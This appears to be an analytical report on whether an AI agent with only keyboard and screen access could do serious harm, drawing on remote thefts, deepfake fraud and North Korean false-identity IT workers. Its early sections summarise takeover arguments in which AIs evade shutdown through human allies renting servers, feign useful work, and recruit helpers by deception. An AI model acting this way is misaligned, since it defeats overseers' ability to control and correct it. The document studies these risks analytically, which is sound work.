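# How much real-world power does keyboard and screen access alone confer?

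## What is the claim, and how can it be tested?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that reads a screen and acts with the mouse, the keyboard and the installed programs, as a remote employee would. AI companies sell such agents for office work and programming. Because an agent has no body, it cannot lift a box or open a door, and some people conclude that it can do only limited harm, however intelligent it becomes. Others answer that a good deal of power in a modern society is already exercised through keyboards, and that people will do physical work for anyone who pays or deceives them.

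Most of this argument concerns future machines, which nobody can observe, but people have acted through computers and phones alone for decades. Thieves have robbed banks from other continents, impostors have held remote jobs under borrowed names, employees have done damage from their own desks, and handlers have directed strangers they never met. For this question, all of them count as screen-only actors, meaning people or AI systems that affect the world only by operating a computer, a phone line or a network connection. Their successes and failures are the closest thing to evidence in this dispute.

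### What a computer gives an agent

An actuator is whatever an agent uses to change its surroundings, such as a robot's arm. A computer-use agent's actuators are keystrokes and clicks, which come in only a few kinds. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), a safety study of agents working on an Ubuntu desktop, lists single, double, triple and right clicks, mouse movements and drags, scrolling, key presses and key combinations. The list doesn't show how much an agent can do, since the same click can close a window or release a payment.

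How much power keyboard and screen access confers depends on the software it reaches. *How Smart Is Your GUI Agent?* (2026) points out that people now use graphical interfaces, the windows and buttons of ordinary programs, for nearly every digital task, from writing a document to navigating a company's internal systems. Through a browser, an agent can reach banks, shops, payroll systems and government forms. It can contact people by email, and by phone or video call if it has access to them. A terminal, where a user types commands for the machine to run directly, lets the agent install software, write its own programs and log in to other computers.

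An AI with only keyboard and screen access has roughly the same equipment as someone who works from home. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, starts from this comparison in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He imagines an AI with no body that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses nearly the same definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). His "powerful AI" has every interface of a person working virtually, so it can, for instance, order materials or give directions to people.

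A remote employee is only a rough match for an agent. She also has a passport, a face and a bank account in her own name, she can visit a bank branch in person when asked, and she can be sent to prison. An agent can't be imprisoned, and it has none of the rest unless somebody lends them. This may matter more than its inability to do physical work, because banks and employers ask for proof of identity more often than they ask for physical work.

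Two agents with the same keyboard and screen access can also differ greatly in authority, meaning what the computer's accounts, credentials and permissions allow its operator to do. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on AI agents, distinguish authority from intelligence, since how well a model reasons does not determine what it is authorized to do. They judge the model together with the software that turns its output into actions, the environment those actions affect, and the person or institution that delegated the task. A reset can undo whatever a short command does to a practice website, but a command of the same length may affect a live bank or hospital.

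In practice, agents often get more authority than they need. *TClone* (2026), a paper on copying live desktop sessions for agents, describes the usual arrangement as ambient authority, meaning that the agent can do whatever the user or the machine can do. A typical desktop holds browser cookies that keep the user logged in, access keys for other computers, personal files and a connection to internal services. In the paper's comparison, an unrestricted machine exposed more than 400 system calls (requests a program makes to the operating system) and over 100,000 files. People and agents doing tasks from a standard test used about a quarter of the calls and a tiny fraction of the files.

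### The argument from the missing body

Kyle Munkittrick takes the sceptical view in Discover's *Why I'm Not Afraid of the Singularity*. He doubts that a superintelligent machine could do something like remove the atmosphere, because it would need "some helping hands out in the world to do its dirty work." His example is Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films. It can start its war only because its makers put it on the military network, with access to nuclear weapons, and then linked a fleet of armed robots to it. Without those two decisions, he thinks, Skynet might have wrecked communications networks but would have done little else outside a computer.

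At its strongest the argument has three premises, and they support one another.

A program can design a factory, but physical work such as pouring the concrete needs hands. Benjamin Alt, Laurie Burns-Mill and Andrew Nelson, who are founding an organisation to work on robot safety, are not complacent about AI, but they write that digital intelligence acts on the physical world "only through human hands."

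A human helper may refuse, ask what the job is for, lose his nerve or go to the police. Munkittrick mocks the idea that clever scientists would fall for the tricks of a program they had built. His better point is that even if the program fooled a few of them, that would still be a long way from an economy that runs without human labour.

An AI runs on servers that people own, power and repair, and that they can switch off. *Memetic Judo #2*, an essay written to rebut the whole argument, presents its opponents' version of this premise as the claim that a system that depends on people for its servers and electricity would probably not turn against them, out of self-interest. Munkittrick similarly remarks that nuclear war would destroy the infrastructure that keeps the attacker running.

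In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that a rogue AI would begin with almost nothing, while governments and large companies already hold the resources. A small advantage in intelligence can decide a chess game, but there both sides begin with equal pieces. He gives the example of Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Alan Turing, whose thinking helped to win the Second World War. They ended the war without significant political power, and Roosevelt and Churchill had no trouble staying in charge even though these men were cleverer than they were.

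The most careful version comes from Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, an American research institute. He and two colleagues tried to work out how an AI could kill every human being through nuclear war, engineered diseases or climate change. He reports in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they found it would be very hard but not impossible. The AI would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the key physical systems, persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing, and then keep operating without human support. Apart from the goal, these requirements match the premises about hands, refusal and servers quite closely.

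But Vermeer's team considered only complete extinction, not global catastrophe or the collapse of society. An agent far from able to kill everyone could still empty a bank or shut down a hospital, so the difficulty of causing extinction doesn't show that smaller harms are difficult too. The broader belief at issue here, that lacking a body keeps harm small, needs evidence about those smaller harms.

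### Karnofsky's other planet, and Alice's arms and legs

In his main reply, Karnofsky imagines a fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, comparable in number to the population of Earth, who are trying to bring down civilisation and can act only over the Internet. He thinks Earth should worry about them, and therefore about an equally large set of AIs without bodies. The means he has in mind are fairly ordinary, and include recruiting allies by deception, threats or honest promises, earning money from research and trading, and operating robots and military equipment remotely.

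Karnofsky also argues that AIs could avoid being switched off. Human allies could rent property and servers in their own names, and the authorities would find this hard to notice because everything would officially belong to people. Or the AIs could appear to keep doing useful work on a company's machines while using them for something else. He grants that the risk of being unplugged would make things harder for the AIs, but he doesn't think it should reassure us much.

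Past cases can test the separate steps of this story by showing whether people have recruited accomplices online, moved money, rented servers under false names and taken control of distant equipment, and how well it went. They cannot test the size of the population, because nobody has ever attacked a society over a network with a workforce that large. Karnofsky supports that size with an estimate that a developer could run several hundred million copies of a human-level system. The thought experiment is also stricter than real life in one respect, because people on another planet would have no relatives on Earth to help them.

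Lee replied to Karnofsky in a comment thread at Understanding AI. He objected to the step in which the AIs build enough weapons to overpower everyone. He asks what an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers would do first. He argues that a large factory needs a permit almost anywhere in the developed world, and the local authorities will want to meet the chief executive. Skilled recruits will work out what they are building, and some will report it. An empty island would need a port and an airport first. Many small secret workshops could make small arms, but he doubts that they could produce the heavy equipment that a global war requires.

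One of Lee's readers replied with a much smaller example. He could earn money today at any number of remote jobs and use it to hire people for physical work in cities he would never visit. Another pointed to warehouses where employees already take items off shelves at a computer's direction, so whoever controlled the computer would need no conspirators. Lee called such examples good ones but had trouble seeing how they led to taking over the world. Both sides may well be right. An errand is cheap and looks innocent, but as the tasks grow from errands toward raising an army, they cost more, and at some point helpers begin to notice. The record of what people have done can help settle where that point is.

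Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an AI that may speak to only one person, Alice. The AI's builders hope to get miraculous new technology from it through her, which requires her to carry out many steps that she does not fully understand. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Alice then serves as the AI's arms and legs.

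An AI that can affect nothing is safe but useless. The argument about Alice is that any channel wide enough to make the AI useful also lets it do things its builders dislike, even if Alice is honest, careful and never deceived about what she has agreed to do. Readers often take the argument for a narrower claim about persuasion, that a clever enough AI could talk any guard into letting it out. Yudkowsky believes that too, and he once won a bet that he could play the AI in a private chat and persuade the other player to release him.

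Unlike a limb, though, Alice can ask what is in the box or call the police. Showing that an AI could act through her does not show how reliable she is, what she costs or how many such people it could direct before one of them talked. Cases can answer these questions about human behaviour by showing whether people perform physical acts for someone they know only through a screen, and whether they understand what they are part of. Amodei makes the same appeal to common experience. He calls the lack of a body the "best possible counterargument" to his worries, then observes that people already do many things for others they have never met. Zhu and Cai report that AI agents have begun to post paid tasks for people. Human cases cannot test the part of the argument that depends on inventions too advanced for anyone to check.

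Sceptics rely on the premises that people can refuse and that physical work needs hands. The first is well documented in the cases, where people often refused. The second is partly out of date as a general statement. In August 2026 Anthropic opened a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard, software through which an AI agent can find a laboratory device, read its measurements and change its settings. Early partners have used it with liquid handlers, microscopes and robotic arms. At QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers, an agent developed a controller that succeeds 99.3% of the time in returning a laser to the exact frequency it needs without human help. The system works only with devices that have a programmable interface, and agents using it can have trouble with physical problems. Researchers at Genentech, a drug company, had to guide the agent to recognise that errors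 from foaming samples were physical failures and not software bugs. Testing the second premise therefore means finding out how much equipment can already be controlled by computer, and how much damage anyone has managed to do through it.

The premise about servers is the hardest to test on people, because nobody can switch a person off. The nearest equivalents are arrests, cancelled accounts and seized machines, but an intruder who loses his server still has his memory and can buy another server, whereas an AI running on that server may lose everything. Vermeer's last requirement, carrying on after human support has gone, has no human counterpart, because every thief in the record lived in a functioning society where he could buy food.

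### How to score a case

A few kinds of event make up most of the record. An intrusion is entry into a computer system without the owner's permission. Ransomware is software that locks an organisation's data so that the attacker can demand payment. Social engineering means getting access, money or action by deceiving people instead of defeating software. An insider is someone who misuses access that an organisation gave them. An industrial control system is the set of computers that runs physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and production lines, and tampering with one is the most direct way to damage a machine from a keyboard.

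These events differ too much to compare by their fame, so the method is to score each one for the same outcomes:

- Money. The amount that left the victim matters less than the retained gain, which is what the thief still holds after blocked transfers, recoveries, seizures and the costs of laundering.
- Physical consequence. This covers stopped production, damaged equipment, injury and death. Lost or stolen data does not count, however much of it there is.
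- Organisational position. A false employee who keeps a job for a year, or an outsider who obtains an administrator's account, has gained something even if no money moves.

An outcome is easier to interpret with four other facts. The first is the gap between what the actor attempted and achieved, because failures show where the limits lie. The second is how many people worked on it and for how long, since a headline may not distinguish a year's work by a team of specialists from an afternoon's work by one teenager. The third and fourth are which acts needed a body and who performed them. A facilitator is a person who performs a physical or identity-bound act for a screen-only actor, knowingly or not. A money mule is a facilitator who receives stolen money and passes it on.

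Facilitators are easy to overlook, as an invented example shows. A man at a desk breaks into a building firm's email, learns that it owes a supplier $400,000, and sends the firm new bank details. The firm pays the money into an account that a student opened in person, with her own passport, because somebody offered her a fee. Her bank blocks $150,000 as suspicious. Over the next few days, she and the thief's cousin withdraw the other $250,000 in cash, keep $50,000 between them and bring him the rest. A newspaper would call this a remote theft, and the man did not leave his chair to commit it.

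The firm sent $400,000, of which the thief kept $200,000. Three people took part. Opening the account and collecting the cash required someone to be physically present, and facilitators did both. An AI agent in the thief's place would still have needed the student, but it would have had no cousin to help and no use for banknotes.

Real investigations have repeatedly found people like the cousin. Jonathan Lusthaus, who had expected cybercrime to be almost purely virtual, told the University of Oxford that he was most surprised by how many offenders knew each other in person. He and Federico Varese later did fieldwork in Romania, where they heard of a small community involved in a single scam from end to end. It had spread from neighbour to neighbour "like a disease," in words Lusthaus reported to the university, and organisers recruited their friends for particular jobs, including work as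 money mules. E. R. Leukfeldt's slides for the Council of Europe similarly describe criminals who find tools and technical skills on online forums, but many core members have social ties offline, and they often find their money mules locally. In *Cybercriminals in the backyard* (The Strategist, 2020), Lusthaus describes cybercrime in general as rooted in the conventional world.

Friends who commit a crime together may do so because they trust each other, not because the crime requires anyone's physical presence. A group with no local ties might manage the same theft with strangers, at a higher price or a higher risk. The acts therefore need separate entries in the score, since the fact that gang members knew each other doesn't show that someone had to go to the bank.

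### What the record leaves out

The best-known cases are extreme. If the claim is that a screen-only actor cannot do more than a certain amount of harm, one well-documented case of greater harm refutes it, however unusual the case. But the same case is almost useless for predicting what the next attempt will achieve. Zhu and Cai apply this rule to AI agents, where a single success shows that something is feasible but not how often it happens. The rule applies equally to human criminals. Estimating a frequency requires counting the failures too, and most failed attempts never make the news.

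The record also omits harm that nobody discovered, such as that done by an undetected spy or by an employee who stole a little each month and retired. This biases the record in the opposite direction from the fame of the extreme cases, because there may be worse harm that nobody discovered. Ransomware is more likely to be on record because it stops an organisation's services and ends in a demand for money, which makes it difficult to keep secret, while a patient intruder who copies documents may stay unnoticed for years.

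Much of what outsiders know about intrusions comes from companies that sell protection against them. Lennart Maschmeyer, Ronald Deibert and Jon Lindsay examined the effect of this in *A tale of two cybers* (2020), using a dataset of public reports by security firms and independent research centres, and three case studies of how operations against civil society were reported. Firms look at only some threats and publish on only some of those. They favour sophisticated attacks on prominent victims, and their reports mostly leave out civil society groups, which cannot pay for expensive protection. Maschmeyer told Cybersecurity Dive that a significant amount of threatening activity is missing from the reports.

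The same study concludes that this kind of reporting serves as advertising as much as intelligence. That is a reason to doubt how it describes attackers, since a firm that sells defences has little to gain from calling an attacker lucky. A company that was attacked may also prefer to blame a brilliant adversary rather than a guessed password, and it may overstate its losses to an insurer or understate them to shareholders. Court findings, regulators' reports and audited accounts are better sources for the sums involved and for who did what, though court findings cover only people who were caught.

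## How much money have remote thieves taken, and how much did they keep?

Bangladesh Bank, the central bank of Bangladesh, keeps dollars in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In February 2016, hackers who had broken into Bangladesh Bank's computers over the Internet ordered payments of about $951 million from that account. Few remote thefts have a fuller public record. American prosecutors charged three members of a North Korean military intelligence agency, a Philippine Senate committee questioned people who had handled the money, and Bangladesh is still trying to recover it through the courts.

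### The Bangladesh Bank theft

The hackers prepared for well over a year. According to a U.S. Department of Justice criminal complaint, they began researching Bangladeshi banks in October 2014. In January 2015 someone posing as a job applicant emailed a link to a supposed résumé to sixteen addresses at the central bank, and at least three of the bank's computers tried to download it. In May 2015, nine months before the theft, someone opened accounts in the Philippines in the names of fictitious people. By February 2016 the hackers could write orders on SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions, as if the bank's staff had approved them.

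A later indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Jon Chang Hyok* (2020), gives the main sums: $951 million attempted, $81 million sent to the Philippines and $20 million sent to Sri Lanka. With the blocked orders and the later recovery added, the account looks like this:

| Item | Amount | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | $951 million | The hackers sent 35 payment orders |
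| Blocked in New York | $850 million | The Fed stopped 30 of the orders |
| Sent to Sri Lanka | $20 million | Banks queried a misspelling and the money came back |
| Sent to the Philippines | $81 million | Four accounts in false names received it |
| Returned from the $81 million | $15 million | A casino junket operator handed it over |
| Still missing | about $66 million | Most of it went through casinos |

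Most of the money never left New York. The first orders were badly formatted, and the hackers had to send them again. On the second attempt, the New York Fed blocked 30 of them, which an internal Bangladesh Bank document valued at $850 million, according to Fortune (2016). A few months later, Fortune reported the Fed's explanation that the 30 orders needed a review for economic sanctions. The Fed suspected fraud only after blocking them.

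Krishna Das and Jonathan Spicer, who investigated the theft for Reuters, found that the word "Jupiter" had raised the most alarm. The receiving branch in Manila was on Jupiter Street, and an oil tanker and a shipping company unconnected to the theft shared the name. A person familiar with the Fed's handling of the theft told them it was a "total fluke" that the Fed did not pay out the whole sum.

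The $20 million transfer to Sri Lanka failed because the order misspelled "foundation" as "fundation" in a nonprofit's name. Deutsche Bank, which was passing the payment along, and the receiving bank both contacted Bangladesh Bank about the error.

The thieves might have got several hundred million dollars more if the branch had been on another street, so $81 million is a poor guide to the most that such a theft can yield. But someone would also have had to withdraw the extra money before a bank froze the accounts, and there was barely enough time to withdraw even the $81 million.

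### The people in Manila

The $81 million arrived in four transfers, of $6 million, $30 million, $20 million and $25 million, at one branch of Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC). The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared*, a Reuters account, traces where the money went next. On Friday 5 February, $22.7 million left one of the accounts. Monday was a holiday in the Philippines, and late that day Bangladesh Bank asked RCBC to freeze the rest. RCBC officials later testified that the requests were wrongly formatted and not marked urgent, and that staff did not get to them until Tuesday evening. Nearly $58 million had left the accounts that morning, and the four together now held $68,305.

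Someone had to open those accounts, and bank officials blamed the branch manager for allowing the false names. She said she had followed instructions from senior officials and was a scapegoat. The money then passed through a remittance firm and into casinos, which were exempt from Philippine money laundering rules at the time. GGRAsia reported that the country's Anti-Money Laundering Council traced $63 million to two casinos in the Manila area.

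At the casinos, the money went to junket operators, who bring in wealthy gamblers and manage their funds. One of them, Kim Wong, testified that two other junket agents had brought in the $81 million, according to the Inquirer's *Part of stolen Bangladeshi funds still in Philippine casinos* (2016). He offered to return money he had received, including $4.63 million in cash that he had allegedly picked up from the house of the remittance firm's owners, according to the Senate of the Philippines' *Guingona Panel Recovers a Part of Bangaladesh Money* (2016). A thief in another country could not have carried that cash himself.

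By the last hearing, the council had a rough breakdown of the $81 million, according to the Senate of the Philippines. Wong had returned $15 million, $21 million had allegedly gone to casinos, $28 million depended on a Supreme Court decision, and $17 million was still missing. Ten years later, in November 2026, the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24.com still counted $15 million as recovered and $66.4 million as lost.

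The hackers therefore kept at most about $66 million, or 7% of what they asked for. If the disputed $28 million never reached them, they kept at most about $38 million, or 4%. Everyone who opened an account, carried cash or ran a gambling table may also have taken a share, and there is no public figure for how much of the rest reached North Korea.

Bangladesh may still recover its loss from RCBC, in which case whoever took the money through the casinos would still have it. In 2024 a New York appeal court let Bangladesh's lawsuit against RCBC go ahead without three of its claims, according to the Inquirer's *RCBC mulls over appeal of NY decision on Bangladesh cyberheist* (2024). The next year a court in Dhaka ordered the seizure of $81 million from RCBC, according to *Court orders seizure of $81mn from Philippines' RCBC* (2025).

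It is also unclear whether the theft was wholly remote at the Bangladeshi end. American prosecutors describe an intrusion that began with deceptive emails. Officials in Dhaka suspected early on that a local group had helped, and a draft charge sheet in June 2026 named 64 accused, including a former central bank governor, according to দৈনিক নয়া দিগন্ত's *আতিউরসহ অভিযুক্ত ৬৪ জন*. Draft charges prove little, and investigators have now missed the deadline for filing their report a hundred times. The next deadline is 30 December.

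Bangladesh was the hackers' largest attempt. The indictment also alleges that they sent $104.1 million out of an African bank in 2016, $60.1 million out of a bank in Taiwan in 2017 and $110 million out of a Mexican state bank in 2018. A Philippine bank found them on its network before they could send anything. No court has tried these allegations, and the hackers may have kept far less than they sent. Prosecutors say the group tried to steal or extort more than $1.3 billion in total from banks and other victims, about 70% of it in the Bangladesh attempt.

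### Bybit: one wallet, $1.5 billion

In February 2025 hackers took more than eighteen times as much as the Manila accounts had received, without using a bank branch. They stole it from Bybit, an exchange where customers trade and store cryptocurrency. According to the company, an attacker gained control of one wallet of ether, a widely traded cryptocurrency, and moved its contents to an unidentified address. The South China Morning Post's *FBI says North Korea stole US$1.5 billion from crypto exchange ByBit* reports that the FBI blamed North Korea within a week and put the theft at about $1.5 billion. The thieves had already converted some of the ether into bitcoin and other assets, and the FBI expected them to launder it further and eventually exchange it for ordinary money.

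Two months after the theft, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, reported that about 69% of the stolen funds remained traceable, 28% had "gone dark," and just under 4%, or little more than $50 million, was frozen. The thieves have since had more than a year and a half to move the rest.

Most cryptocurrencies record every payment on a public ledger, so investigators can trace stolen coins from one address to another. But to take them back, investigators need the coins to reach an exchange or another company that will freeze them. The thieves may therefore still have controlled most of the traceable 69%, although they could not spend it as freely as clean money. Its dollar value to them is also uncertain, because the price of ether moves a great deal and launderers take a fee.

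About four-fifths of the Bangladeshi money that reached Manila was not recovered either. The two thefts differ more in what happened earlier. Requests from Bangladesh Bank's computers had to go through other banks, which stopped or returned more than 90% of the amount requested, while Bybit's funds went directly from its wallet to the thieves' address.

### Theft by persuasion

Many remote thieves trick people into sending them money and never break into a computer system. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the company's UK-based chief financial officer and asked for a secret transaction. The employee was suspicious at first, but then joined a video call with what appeared to be the finance chief and several colleagues. According to Hong Kong police, everyone else on the call was a deepfake,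 an AI-generated imitation of a real person. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about US$25 million) to five Hong Kong bank accounts.

The thieves had no authority over Arup's money, so they deceived someone who did. Stronger passwords would not have helped, since the employee used the company's payment system as intended. The deepfakes took the place of a face, which is one of the things an agent without a body lacks. The thieves also needed the five bank accounts, and somebody had to open those or hand over control of them.

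Arup lost far more than most victims of this kind of fraud. The broadest count of ordinary cases comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports from the public. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers just over a million complaints, with losses of $20.877 billion, 26% more than in 2024. The mean loss given below for each crime type is its total loss divided by its number of complaints.

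| Crime type, 2025 | Complaints | Reported loss | Mean per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | $20.88 billion | $20,699 |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | about $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | about $123,000 |
| Technical and customer support fraud | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | about $44,700 |
| Extortion | 89,129 | $122 million | about $1,370 |
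| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | about $1,130 |

In a business email compromise, a criminal takes over or imitates an email account that the victim trusts and uses it to redirect a payment, as in the previous section's invented example of a building firm. Arup's loss was about 200 times the mean loss per complaint of this kind, and the theft from Bybit was about 12,000 times that mean.

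The mean losses probably overstate a typical case, because a few very large losses pull them up. The overall mean was $20,699 per complaint, but people under 20 lost about $2,100 on average and people over 60 about $38,000. The yearly total leaves out much of the world's fraud, because many victims never complain and most who do are in the United States. All of these figures are victims' losses. The thieves kept less, because banks froze or returned some payments and helpers took a share.

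Thieves take much more of this money by deception than by intrusion. The FBI attributes $17.7 billion of the losses to "cyber-enabled fraud". Its five types of "cyber threat" (data breaches, ransomware, other malicious software, networks of hijacked computers and stolen phone numbers) add up to about $518 million. The real gap is smaller, because companies often leave out or under-report what an intrusion cost them. Still, the largest category of loss was investment fraud, in which victims willingly send money for investments that turn out not to exist.

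In the usual version, a stranger contacts the victim by text message, social media or dating app, then moves the conversation to a private chat. The victim sends cryptocurrency to a fake trading platform that shows profits. Victims who try to withdraw the profits are told to pay taxes and fees first. The FBI attributes $7.2 billion of the year's losses to these cryptocurrency schemes. It says that organised criminal groups in Southeast Asia run most of them, using trafficking victims as forced labour. Stealing this much took a large workforce, so the total doesn't show what one skilled person could take with a laptop. But much of the workforce's job was writing messages, which a computer-use agent can also do.

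Criminals already use AI in some of these thefts. The FBI marked 22,364 of the 2025 complaints as AI-related, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the year's total losses. The label covers any use of AI in the crime, from a faked voice to a scam that uses AI as its sales pitch.

### Yearly totals for ransomware and stolen cryptocurrency

The FBI's figures are almost useless for estimating ransomware revenue. It received 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025, with reported losses of only $32 million. The FBI calls this total artificially low because some organisations report no amount, others report directly to a field office, and the total normally excludes lost business, time and equipment.

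Chainalysis, a company that analyses cryptocurrency payments, put the year's ransoms at about $820 million, roughly 25 times as much. It identifies the addresses that gangs use and adds up the payments to them recorded on public ledgers. This method covers victims in every country and doesn't depend on their honesty, but it misses payments to addresses nobody has yet linked to a gang. Chainalysis also sells tracing services, so, like the security firms discussed earlier, it has a commercial interest in the subject.

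Ransomware payments fell by about 8% in 2025 while the number of attacks that gangs claimed rose by about 50%, according to The Defiant's *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025*. Income per claimed attack therefore fell by nearly 40%. Gangs may exaggerate their claims, but attacking more victims does not appear to have brought in more money. These figures don't measure the damage to victims, who can lose weeks of production whether they pay or not.

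Chainalysis also estimates cryptocurrency thefts by tracing the stolen coins. In 2025 thieves took more than $3.4 billion worldwide, and North Korea took about 59% of it, or roughly $2 billion, as Garcia (2025) reported in *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again*. These figures exclude the wages that North Koreans earn in remote jobs under false names. North Korea's share is less certain than the total because attributing a theft to North Korea takes judgement.

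Bybit makes up about three-quarters of North Korea's total. Without that theft, North Korea would have taken around $500 million that year, and the world total would have been more than two-fifths lower. A theft from one wallet can double an annual total like this, so it is a poor basis for predicting the next year. The fraud losses reported to the FBI come from hundreds of thousands of separate victims and are much steadier. Across all types of complaint, losses rose from $12.5 billion in 2023 to $16.6 billion in 2024, and then to $20.9 billion.

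### Why stolen coins need fewer hands

Money in a bank is an entry in a ledger that the bank controls. To steal it, a thief needs a second bank to credit the amount to an account, and that account has to be in somebody's name. Banks ask for identity documents when they open an account. They can also hold, query or reverse a transfer, and they close for weekends and holidays.

Cryptocurrency transfers don't need a bank's approval, and in general nobody can reverse them. Anyone who has a wallet's private key, a long secret number, can move the coins in that wallet at any hour. A program can quickly create a new address to receive them, without giving a name or showing a passport. An AI agent that obtained a key could carry out every step of such a theft.

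The American indictment describes a single group of hackers who stole from both banks and cryptocurrency companies. For the bank thefts, they needed accounts in Taiwan, Cambodia, South Korea and elsewhere. Before a theft from a Maltese bank in 2019, one of them discussed with a money launderer, Ghaleb Alaumary, which accounts could receive the transfers. In 2018, they broke into a Pakistani bank and made cash machines pay out about $6.1 million, but accomplices had to collect the cash at the machines. But when they stole from cryptocurrency companies, including about $75 million from one in Slovenia, the coins went straight to wallets they controlled.

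Some criminals avoid the bank by having the victim exchange the money for cryptocurrency. A company that pays a ransom in bitcoin, or a retired person who buys coins for a fake trading platform, passes the identity checks honestly and then sends the coins to the thief, unknowingly doing the job of a money mule. More than half of the losses in the FBI's 2025 complaints, $11.4 billion, were connected to cryptocurrency in some way.

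When the money stays in banks, thieves still need mules, and some mules are scam victims themselves. In March 2025 an elderly person in Missouri who was buying a property received an email from someone posing as the title company and wired over $1.3 million to a stranger's account. The FBI learned that the account's owner had fallen for a different scam, in which someone pretends to overpay the victim and asks for the excess back. The scammers had told the owner to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A month later a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account, and its bank recalled the money because the first case had already led to a freeze.

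Remote thieves need even more help to steal gold. The FBI counted about 725 complaints in 2025 of schemes in which couriers collect cash or precious metals from victims. Reported losses were $311.8 million, or about $430,000 per complaint, more than three times the mean for business email compromise. The thief has to trust a stranger with the gold, but these figures suggest that the risk can be worth taking.

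Thieves need other people again when they want to spend stolen coins. If a government wants to buy fuel or machine parts, most sellers want dollars or another national currency, and large exchanges check customers' identities before paying those out. Thieves therefore turn to brokers who exchange tainted coins for clean money for a fee. They can now hire this help without having their own contacts in a place like Manila. Chainalysis estimates that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of it through nearly 1,800 active wallets, up from a handful a few years earlier.

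An AI agent might need less of that help than a person or a government would. It doesn't need food or housing, and it could buy some useful things, such as server time and freelance work, with cryptocurrency. But the sellers are people and companies, and many of them would want to know who was paying for a large order.

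## Can someone no one has met get a job or a position of trust?

Thousands of North Koreans have held remote jobs, mostly in software, at foreign companies that thought they had hired somebody else. They work from China, Russia or North Korea under false or borrowed names, and most of their pay goes to the North Korean government. United Nations sanctions forbid other countries from giving them work permits. They are about the closest human precedent for a computer-use agent with a job, because their employers know them only through a screen.

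CrowdStrike, a security company, counted more than 320 companies that North Korean IT workers had infiltrated in the year to August 2025, over three times as many as a year earlier, according to Fortune (2025). The fraud has since spread beyond IT, according to The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026). Even a US federal agency hired one of the workers, according to Alger's *US Government Hired a North Korean IT Worker, FBI Investigating* (2026).

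### From a false name to a salary

The workers belong to teams, each with a manager who holds every worker to a quota of at least $10,000 a month and makes sure they have identity documents and accounts for receiving pay. The fullest public account of these teams is *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of 11 countries that tracks breaches of the sanctions on North Korea (officially the DPRK).

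Some of the identities are invented, with an AI-generated face and forged papers. One forger in Pakistan has supplied the teams with passports, driving licences, utility bills and university diplomas. For a job on an American payroll, a real American's name is more useful, because the employer reports the wages to the tax and social security authorities. Some of these names are stolen and others are rented from their owners. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, ran a website where overseas workers could buy or rent them, and he managed as many as 871 identities, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme*. Using a stolen name requires no help from anyone in the right country at this stage, as long as its owner doesn't notice.

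Applying for jobs doesn't require a local helper either, but getting an offer takes many applications. Nisos, a security company, studied one North Korean team and counted more than 166,000 applications and 76 job offers, or roughly one offer per 2,200 applications (2026). Another worker ran at least 12 personas across Europe and the United States and used some of them to vouch for others.

The interview is the first time the employer expects to see a face. *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, describes how accomplices appeared on camera while the worker blamed technical trouble and moved the conversation to a phone call or text chat. Sometimes the worker took control of the accomplice's computer and did the technical part of the interview. More recently, workers have used deepfake video and audio, which can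 make the accomplice unnecessary. They still pay Americans to appear on camera, so deepfakes presumably don't always work.

Some employers then ask for a drug test, which software cannot take. In Georgia, two Americans took these tests for overseas workers who were using the Americans' names, according to the Justice Department. One of the two, Alexander Travis, was an active-duty soldier at the time.

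Next the employer posts a laptop to the new employee's home, and someone there has to receive it. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* describes how Matthew Knoot of Nashville received laptops addressed to "Andrew M.", a real American whose identity the group had stolen. Knoot logged on and installed software that let a North Korean in China operate the machines, so Andrew M. seemed to the employers to be working from Nashville. A home that hosts laptops like this is called a laptop farm. The worker usually needs its owner for longer than any other helper, because the laptop has to stay switched on and connected until the job ends.

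The daily work requires no further physical presence. The workers are often competent programmers and may hold several jobs at once. One group in China used at least two false personas to keep jobs at more than eight companies.

Finally, the worker needs a way to receive pay. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes how Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, of New Jersey, set up shell companies with accounts that received millions of dollars from employers, and sent much of it abroad. Didenko routed his clients' pay through money transmission companies, so that nobody had to open an American bank account in person. The monitoring team reports that payment platforms have shut down some accounts and delayed or blocked some wages, and that some workers have moved toward cryptocurrency as a result.

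### What the workers buy from other people

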